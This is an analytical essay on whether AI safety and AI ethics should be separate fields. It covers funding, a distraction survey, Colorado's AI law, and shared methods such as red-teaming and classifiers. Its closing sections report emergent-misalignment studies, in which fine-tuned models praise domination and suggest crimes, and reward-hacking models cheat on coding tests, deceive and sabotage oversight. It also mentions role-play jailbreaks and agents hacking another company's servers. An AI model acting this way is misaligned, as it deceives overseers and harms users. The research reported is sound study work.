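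Separationists can say that nothing would be lost if the experts in step 5 advised other bodies, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). This reply has become weaker in the United States. In Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), the transcript of an online event the research institute hosted in January 2026, Nelson said the Trump administration had shut down or constrained the regulatory levers of such agencies. Her examples were the EEOC, which had looked at discrimination by employers' AI tools; the consumer finance bureau, which had looked at fraudulent claims about AI; and the Federal Trade Commission, which had watched for monopoly in the industry.

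Nelson served in the Biden administration and did not list the cases that had stopped. If her account is right, though, an American AI body that stops working on discrimination cannot assume another agency will take it up. But an AI institute with a broad remit would have answered to the same president, so her account does not show that work on present harms would have been safer there.

The "safety-washing" in step 6 can work in either direction. A company could run expensive tests for bioweapons knowledge and ignore biased loan decisions, or publish fairness reports and avoid outside checks on its most dangerous models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give no example of a company using the narrow meaning of "safety" this way.

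### Critics on the left who reject the banner

The broad conception also has critics who care mostly about present harms. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, responded to Harris's speech two weeks later in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He thought that joining the two camps under the phrase "safe AI" was clever politics, but that people who care about AI's real-world harms should resist it. He argued that a well-funded community worried about extinction increasingly set the terms of the debate and drew attention from harms happening now, but his main objection was to the word "safety".

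Chen took his example from *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. Officials under President Truman wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and presented this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, the phrase implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers then focused on making the police more professional and on whether authorities followed correct procedure when they arrested, imprisoned or executed people. Chen says these reforms helped enlarge American prisons, although the reformers wanted equality.

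He feared that AI policy would go the same way. Governments would set standards, require reports and order audits in the name of safety, but activists would have no way to object to constant surveillance or the weakening of workers' power, which Chen believes make AI profitable. An employer could pass a bias audit and go on recording its staff's every keystroke.

Murakawa's history shows that a shared slogan can narrow what reformers ask for, but it cannot show that "AI safety" has done so, and Chen wrote too early to have such evidence. By Nelson's account, the Trump administration curbed the agencies policing AI discrimination, and it would probably have done so under any slogan. Chen's claim about what the term "AI safety" leaves out is better supported, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini say much the same. They write that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the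 language of harm reduction, and that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people already harmed. Even the broad conception of safety would therefore leave out part of AI ethics.

Separate names would suit both Chen and Yudkowsky for opposite reasons, since each thinks the other's camp is taking over. But their worries about names don't rule out working with the other camp on a particular bill.

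### Four ways to treat the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of four ways of dealing with the tension between AI safety and AI ethics.

In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. This can be useful because it shows whose evidence counts, who defines "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and how money influences the debate. But it often turns into personal attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples are attributing malign intent to the founding figures of AI safety and dismissing ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers". Yudkowsky's guess about the motives of people who work on bias is the same kind of attack.

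Disengagement means refusing to deal with the substance of the disagreement, for instance by calling it community drama or insisting on technical work. The pair classified about 95% of the papers they collected from the two fields as taking this approach. They concede that it can spare researchers divisive arguments, keep them working towards concrete goals and protect an institution's funding from political polarisation. These benefits are the separationists' main argument, though the pair would rather build bridges between the fields. They think disengagement lets caricatures of each camp survive, makes bad policy decisions more likely and may even worsen political polarisation.

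So disengagement might protect against polarisation or contribute to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not test either possibility. They studied the content of research papers, not changes in budgets, and they list the influence of funding as an open question. Disengagement could have both effects if it protects quickly and polarisation takes years to harden.

In compartmentalised coexistence, the two camps share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas, one on fairness and the other on alignment. This lets a broad coalition present a united front to regulators without settling deep disagreements. But problems that belong to both fields may get no attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had also biased the models against marginalised groups. If one team handles toxic speech and another handles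 bias, nobody may be responsible for that side effect. The camps may also reinvent each other's ideas, or mention each other's concerns only for appearance's sake.

Critical bridging requires people to state where they disagree and cooperate where they can. They might hold structured debates, define a problem together or design tests that serve both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this mode, but they defend bridging only research problems, not communities or worldviews. They say that bridging communities or worldviews may not be feasible or desirable, since separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken. They also admit that bridging could dilute meaningful governance of AI in some settings.

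A researcher who studies bias and one who studies deception could design a test together even if the campaign groups they support never sign the same letter. Work on bridging problems is therefore compatible with renaming, and even with distancing between organisations. It is harder to combine with narrowing, since an institute that is not allowed to study bias cannot easily take part in joint work on it.

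### One policy, different reasons

The constitutional-law concept of an "incompletely theorised agreement" makes the idea of alliance without merger more precise. Parties to such an agreement support the same measure without agreeing on why it is right. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that people concerned with near-term and long-term harms from AI should seek this kind of agreement. They say it suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least for now, and the parties need to act urgently on a shared practical matter. They note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way.

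Suppose a bill requires AI companies to let outside auditors examine their models. A civil-rights group might support it because auditors could find discrimination, and a group worried about extinction might support it because they could find signs that a model deceives its developers. Neither group has to accept the other's view of what matters most, and each can campaign under its own name. The conservative letter of May 2026, which lists a mix of concerns, shows that such combinations are possible.

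Stix and Maas suggested four areas for agreement:

- norms for publishing AI research that criminals or others could misuse
- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- protection of citizens from hidden manipulation by those who control AI systems

Military AI was already an example, because activists, lawyers and organisations from both sides, including Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, had worked on it for years. The institute's involvement shows that a preference for precise labels is compatible with a mixed coalition. On manipulation, one side worries about surveillance by companies and governments today, and the other worries that a future generation might use AI to fix its values in place indefinitely.

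Their evidence that cooperation helps comes from earlier technologies. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley gave outsiders a distorted picture of the field, and the divided community missed its chance to promote political interest in responsible development. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, by contrast, agreed on standards for work that combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept a consensus on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

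These three cases were hand-picked, and none closely resembles the AI dispute. The biologists and the missile scientists mostly wanted the same thing for similar reasons, whereas researchers in AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety disagree about what matters. The cases show that experts who agree on a policy have more influence than experts who quarrel in public. The human-rights declaration is better evidence on whether people who disagree about fundamentals can keep such an agreement going.

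Stix and Maas themselves see three dangers in such an agreement. It may break down suddenly when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may be so vague, such as a promise that developers will be responsible, that it requires no action from anyone. They advise the parties to agree on specific measures.

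Their first area, publication norms, has turned out to be difficult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers in which the two fields engage with each other disagree about how much centralised control over AI is justified. Many treat openness as a misuse risk and recommend releasing models in stages. Others ask who will control AI systems, and who will be able to afford them, if companies keep the best ones closed. People who reason in these two ways may want opposite laws on open models, and no choice of wording would produce agreement. By contrast, the papers largely agree that competition between developers undermines safety precautions.

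In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas suggest that a single institution have separate departments for separate concerns. This would give Yudkowsky the different experts he wants while keeping bias within the institution's remit. It conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that companies should stop dividing ethics teams from safety teams, and it would not help an institute whose political opponents object to one of the departments.

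Bristow and colleagues also dispute the separationists' view of polarisation. They point out that political scientists regard sorting people into mutually exclusive camps as a risk factor for destructive conflict. A population with mixed opinions contains more "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the side they are not expected to support. An ethics scholar who takes extinction seriously would be one, as would a Republican who worries about biased hiring software. If separation sorts people more strictly, it could encourage the hostility its supporters want to avoid. The argument is strongest against distancing, because a group that changes its name but keeps its partners does not sort people into camps.

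### Where the positions part

Full separation, the broad conception and alliance without merger rest partly on different values. But their supporters also expect different answers to several factual questions:

- Does attention to catastrophe take attention and money away from present harms, or the other way round? If the two compete, each field has a reason to want its own budget, and a single field would have to ration.
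- How much of the research is really the same? Harding and Kirk-Giannini need the overlap to be large, while an alliance needs only a few shared problems. Yudkowsky's case for separate experts is stronger if there is little overlap.
- Do civil-rights and ethics groups bring catastrophic-risk safety more support than they cost it? An alliance makes political sense only if they do, and the answer may differ between a Democratic state legislature and a Republican Congress.
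- When an AI body drops bias or harmful content, does anyone else deal with it? Albergotti's comparison with OSHA assumes that someone does, and Nelson's account of the federal agencies gives reason to doubt it.
- Do politicians who attack a body for "woke" work leave it alone once it has changed its name or remit, and do their successors? The political argument for separation fails if the attacks continue anyway, or if dropping one subject encourages opponents to demand that it drop another.

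## Whether attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms

The distraction argument is that work on catastrophic risk uses limited attention, money and researchers that would otherwise go to helping people whom AI harms now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* lists this as one of two tensions that limit collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. The other is engineers' complaint that ethicists' recommendations are too hard to turn into working systems.

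### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded.

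Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these recommendations, and that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and power was collecting in a few hands. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

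The reply also made two points that have little to do with distraction. The first was that talk of powerful minds moves responsibility from the companies to the machines. The second was that decisions about AI should not be left to unelected technology leaders, a point on which it agreed with the letter, or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. It argued for giving a say to the people AI affects most, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.

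Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, developed the argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care as present harms. They also suggested that AI companies distract regulators from such harms by publishing alarming research about imaginary scenarios, which lets the companies get away with voluntary promises.

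Hanna and Bender called machines that go rogue a fantasy. That claim has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a real danger can also draw attention away from other harms.

The charge that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms combines two factual claims with a moral one, and they need separate treatment. The factual claims are that talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms and that it moves money and researchers away from them. The implied moral claim is that it is wrong to leave out the people whom AI harms, even if they lose no attention or money as a result.

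### What people worry about

The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

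Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the topic would differ between groups but the quality of the writing would not.

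The first experiment asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. The researchers realised that this question mixed up several things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third used all of these measures. The table shows how much the average ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

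| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | –0.42 | +0.11 |

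Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If anything, they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Only one result supports the distraction argument, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The 95% interval in Study 3, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about –0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one.

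The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post by a writer worried about existential risk, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

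A survey experiment cannot rule out that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas the critics had in mind months of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through that coverage, so the experiment measured the effect of a little more of it. Participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings.

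The scales may not capture how serious people think a harm is. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, though few people on either side of the argument would say that human extinction and biased software are equally bad.

A much smaller survey, by a participant in an introductory AI safety course, had similar results. It asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias and no less willing to support research funding for it, and they were more willing to support policy on it (a standardised effect of 0.23). Concern about the two subjects correlated weakly (r = 0.28). With so few people, though, the true correlation could lie between about 0.07 and 0.47, and the survey could have detected only a large drop in concern about bias. The greater support for bias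 policy may also be due to chance, since it was the one significant result among several tests.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that extinction risk has captured the public's attention. After testing messages on 1,063 people and reviewing earlier evidence, the researchers concluded that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

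None of this covers what institutions pay attention to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals. But it says they don't settle who sets agendas or where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

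The evidence from 2023, when this criticism was new, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which is evidence against the claim that concern about extinction had distracted his government. At the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better places to address present harms. The summit did give present harms less attention, which was harmless only if those other processes addressed them.

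### Money and researchers

Funding for AI safety is easier to count than funding for AI ethics. Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, maintains the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with about $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion planned for 2026. The whole list totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

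Both totals are rough. Manifund warns that many of its figures are guesses and that some money appears twice, because donors on the list give to one another. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation covers a programme that also deals with a present harm, AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of the programme's grants.

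On the other side, ten American foundations have promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of Manifund's total for 2025. Much of it will go to work outside AI ethics, because it is spread over democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The first grants included $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists DAIR among the organisations that got the same amount.

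These figures are not good enough to compare the two fields. Humanity AI is one coalition, and its members also make grants outside it. Neither total includes what universities and governments spend, or what AI companies spend on their own staff. The philanthropic gap is probably real, given its size, but showing displacement would require evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms.

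Coefficient, the largest donor to AI safety, probably isn't diverting money from work on AI's present harms. It grew partly out of GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If it weren't interested in AI catastrophe, the money it spends on AI safety might well have gone to something like malaria prevention. AI ethics groups also kept their own donors when the risk of extinction from AI entered the news. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, a few months after the pause letter.

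The same researcher can often do either kind of work. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI in its call for founders of new organisations, so a researcher could apply to test models for deception but not to audit hiring software. Such funding could plausibly draw researchers from one field into the other, but nobody has followed their careers closely enough to say how many have moved.

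Counts of people and papers do not settle whether attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms. By one rough estimate, full-time workers in AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, but there is no matching figure for AI ethics. *Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, counted papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found nearly equal numbers, with 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. It sorted the papers with keywords and a language model. The count left out preprints, where much safety work appears, and would also miss ethics research published in law or sociology journals. The paper also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, which shows how rarely the two work together but not whether one is drawing researchers from the other.

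### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado is a good place to check whether concern about catastrophe pushed present harms off the legislative agenda. In May 2024 the state passed one of the first comprehensive AI laws in the United States, aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems. Two years later it replaced the law with a much weaker one.

Colorado's 2024 law required organisations that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 legislative session and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. The state postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026,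 according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

In the spring of 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending. A committee of legislators from both parties recommended changes, and Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It had broad support in both parties, and its sponsors included four legislative leaders, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

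The new law covers automated technology that organisations use to make "consequential decisions" about people. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. CFO Dive found that it drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. It also ends mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, and makes allowances for insurers, creditors and health-care organisations, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the original never took effect.

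Accounts broadly agree on who wanted the change. Industry criticised the law from the start, and xAI challenged it in court. Polis and other state officials worried about innovation and competition. The White House had issued an executive order against state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to preempt such laws (override them with federal rules) among the developments behind the repeal, along with Europe's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act. None of these accounts mentions a catastrophic-risk group or an argument that extinction matters more than discrimination.

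The nearest thing to a link is Musk, who signed the pause letter in 2023 and owned xAI when it sued in 2026. But xAI's complaint was about a vague legal duty, and the company would have had the same commercial reasons to object if Musk had never worried about extinction.

The Colorado case therefore counts against the idea that catastrophic-risk advocates push aside laws on present harms. It does not rule out a milder complaint, that a well-funded AI safety movement stood by while industry dismantled a law on AI harm. The accounts show who attacked the law but contain much less information about who could have defended it and did not. EPIC said the replacement removed "important safety and testing requirements", so at least one of the law's defenders saw it as a safety law.

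### The claim that data cannot settle

Even if better figures showed no displacement, with funding for both fields rising every year, they would not fully answer the DAIR reply, which asked for affected people to have a say as well as for a share of the attention. Human Rights Watch (2023) made a similar demand that October, when it joined 86 human rights and civil rights organisations in asking Congress to consult affected communities on AI laws.

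A town council that plans its flood defences without including the people on the lowest street wrongs them even if it spends no less on their drains. Displacement data cannot be used to detect that kind of wrong, because they compare funding and news coverage with what would have happened otherwise. Even if the data showed that money had moved from work on bias to work on bioweapons, someone would still have to show that the move was a mistake.

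On behalf of poorer countries, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions the wealthy countries that treat existential risk as the most important risk, though it does not dismiss that risk. It quotes an earlier criticism that their framing seeks to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example of actual suffering is the misinformation that people in Kenya faced before chatbots existed.

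The usual defense of attention to catastrophe appeals to scale. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, including some of the people AI harms now, such as rejected job applicants and people shown in fake photographs. A doctor who treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle does not wrong the second patient. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, uses related reasoning against *Nature*, whose editors asked people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

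Critics can reply in three ways. First, the calculation needs a probability of catastrophe, which Hanna and Bender would put close to zero. Second, even if the probability is higher, scale justifies spending more on preventing catastrophe, but not making decisions without the people most exposed to harm. Third, some obligations do not depend on scale. A company whose software wrongly rejects a tenant owes that tenant a remedy, even if the company also helps prevent a pandemic. If victims must wait until the larger danger has passed, they may wait forever, since more capable systems keep bringing new dangers. *Mind the Gap!* calls this "deferred justice".

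The third reply is the best, but it does not apply to everyone. A private charity that studies loss of control didn't reject the tenant, and owes the tenant no more than a cancer charity does. A company that sells the software owes the tenant a great deal, and so does a government that regulates the software or uses it on its citizens. The moral claim is therefore a weak objection to specialist research groups but a strong one to governments that stop dealing with bias.

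### Whether separation answers the charge

Separation might make the argument somewhat less heated. If work on extinction had its own name, nobody could accuse it of taking over a term that should also cover wrongful arrests. Legislators could fund each subject without deciding which is the real "AI safety". That would settle the dispute over the label, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Chen each wanted. It would do much less to settle the dispute over funding, since even under the existing name Coefficient rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophe.

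The charge that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms becomes more accurate when a public institute narrows its remit. If the institute drops bias but keeps the same budget, staff who might have tested for discrimination test for something else, and the displacement within that institute is by design. Nelson's account of the federal agencies already made it doubtful that another American body would take over the work, and Colorado's retreat makes it more doubtful.

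Distancing catastrophic-risk work from AI ethics does not redirect any money, but it strengthens the moral complaint, because the groups left out of joint campaigns often represent the people DAIR's writers wanted included. A catastrophic-risk organisation could have answered part of this complaint without changing its name or its research, for instance by telling Colorado's legislators that it supported the duty to prevent discrimination. Separationists would expect conservatives to hold that support against the organisation.

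## Which technical methods the two kinds of work share

Critics of separation say it would split a shared set of methods between two groups of people. Researchers in both fields train models from feedback, attack them, filter their output, examine their inner workings and ask outsiders to check them. In most cases the same method works for both kinds of harm, but using it well takes different knowledge for each.

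### The methods compared

Training from feedback carries over best between the two kinds of work. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which teaches it to write but not to be helpful or decent. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of its answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. In a cheaper version, another AI system makes the comparisons, guided by written principles. The procedure is the same whatever the raters dislike, so it can teach a model both to avoid slurs and to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas.

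*Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine learning researchers turned ethics into a technical problem, traces alignment to the gap between predicting web text and following instructions "helpfully and safely". *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* treats social bias as one form of the alignment problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields is their shared interest in learning human values and preferences.

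Still, the two fields worry about different weaknesses in the method. Ethics researchers ask whose preferences the raters represent, and some doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Safety researchers worry that raters may approve work too complicated for them to check, such as ten thousand lines of code with a hidden fault.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Both kinds of work can often use the same attacks. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) may ask the model to play a character with no rules, and the same prompt may get it to tell racist jokes or explain how to build a bomb. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers on jailbreaking in both the ethics and the safety literature. Judging the results is harder to share because it takes different knowledge. People from the group that a joke insults may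 notice things that other testers miss, but that does not help them tell whether a recipe for a toxin would work.

An output classifier is a model that scores another model's output and blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, has a single list of hazard categories that includes hate speech, sexual content and weapons of mass destruction, so the same engineering serves both kinds of work, but the right threshold differs. An overcautious hate speech filter can block a historian who needs to quote a slur, and it silences the people it was supposed to protect. Failing to block one set of bioweapon instructions could do more harm than wrongly blocking a thousand chemistry questions. A classifier that checks one message at a time may also miss an AI agent that does harm through a series of harmless-looking steps.

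Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that safety and ethics researchers both use tools that estimate which parts of an input influenced a decision. Both also use autoencoders, which compress a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Ethics researchers have used them to find bias, and safety researchers have used them to find concepts. But researchers in the two fields explain models to different people. A rejected loan applicant needs a reason she can act on, such as a debt she could pay off. An engineer looking for signs of deception needs to know what happens inside the model, even if no customer could follow the explanation. Methods that trace the circuits inside a language model are common in safety research and still rare in ethics.

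Outside audits in the two fields share legal and institutional problems more than technical ones. In both, the auditor needs access, independence from the company, and permission to publish. The ethics literature contributed model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and how its makers tested it. The safety literature uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. An auditor can often test a hiring program for bias from outside, by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Testing what a frontier model could do if misused may require the company to switch off its safeguards.

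Incident reporting lets regulators and other companies learn from failures, as it does in aviation. One reporting system could cover both fields, with the same rules on deadlines, confidentiality and penalties. It would catch bias less reliably than break-ins by AI agents, though. A company knows when its agents break into another company's servers, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program has treated a thousand similar people the same way. To detect bias, regulators would also need regular statistics from companies.

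### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence of a technical connection between everyday harmful content and loss of control came from an accidental discovery. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. The training data was 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

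*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the team's controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because it shows that flawed code alone is not enough. The model may have learned what sort of assistant slips flaws into a user's program without telling them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

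In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment from code to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science), with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked every copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

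Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Broad misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad data did more than weaken learned refusals.

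Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with an automatic grader that rewarded incorrect answers, instead of giving it wrong answers as examples. The model also became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

Misalignment rates vary widely with the setup. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while 99% of answers stayed coherent. In the OpenAI team's mixtures of good and bad examples, bad health advice caused misalignment when it made up a quarter of the total, but insecure code had to make up three quarters. The choice of examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected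 5% of the bad data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%.

Bad medical advice is a content harm because a patient who follows it can get hurt today. Experiments suggest that training a model on such advice can also make it express a wish to control people, which worries researchers who study catastrophic risk. A company can't fully separate the two problems by giving them to different teams, because the team that cleans the medical data may also change how the model answers questions about power.

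The OpenAI team proposed a mechanism for the connection. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One of them responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the original training text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misbehaviour. On this account, a model learns many characters during its original training, and narrow bad data brings out one of the unpleasant ones.

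In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text these features reflected and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If they are right, models learn to play a power-seeking character partly from fiction and abuse on the internet.

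The evidence closest to loss of control is more mixed. Wang and colleagues also examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, for instance by satisfying the test without solving the problem. These models scored zero on the 44 questions, but they showed more deception and more sabotage of human oversight. Nearly all the other results concern what models say when asked a question, such as praising domination, rather than what they do.

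### Disputes over the explanation

Later work confirmed the effect but questioned its cause and reach. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They fine-tuned six open models and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was –0.73. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

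One of their experiments bears on whether a safeguard carries over between harm types. They took a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time, and removed from its internal activity the pattern associated with its misalignment. The rate fell to 1.30%. But when they removed the same pattern from a model trained on insecure code, that model's rate rose to 15.28%. Engineers can use the same method on both models, but a repair designed for one can make the other worse.

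Li and colleagues used another AI system to score harmfulness, and its scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores (a correlation of about 0.6). They also tested only training by example, whereas Wang and colleagues found the effect after training by reward.

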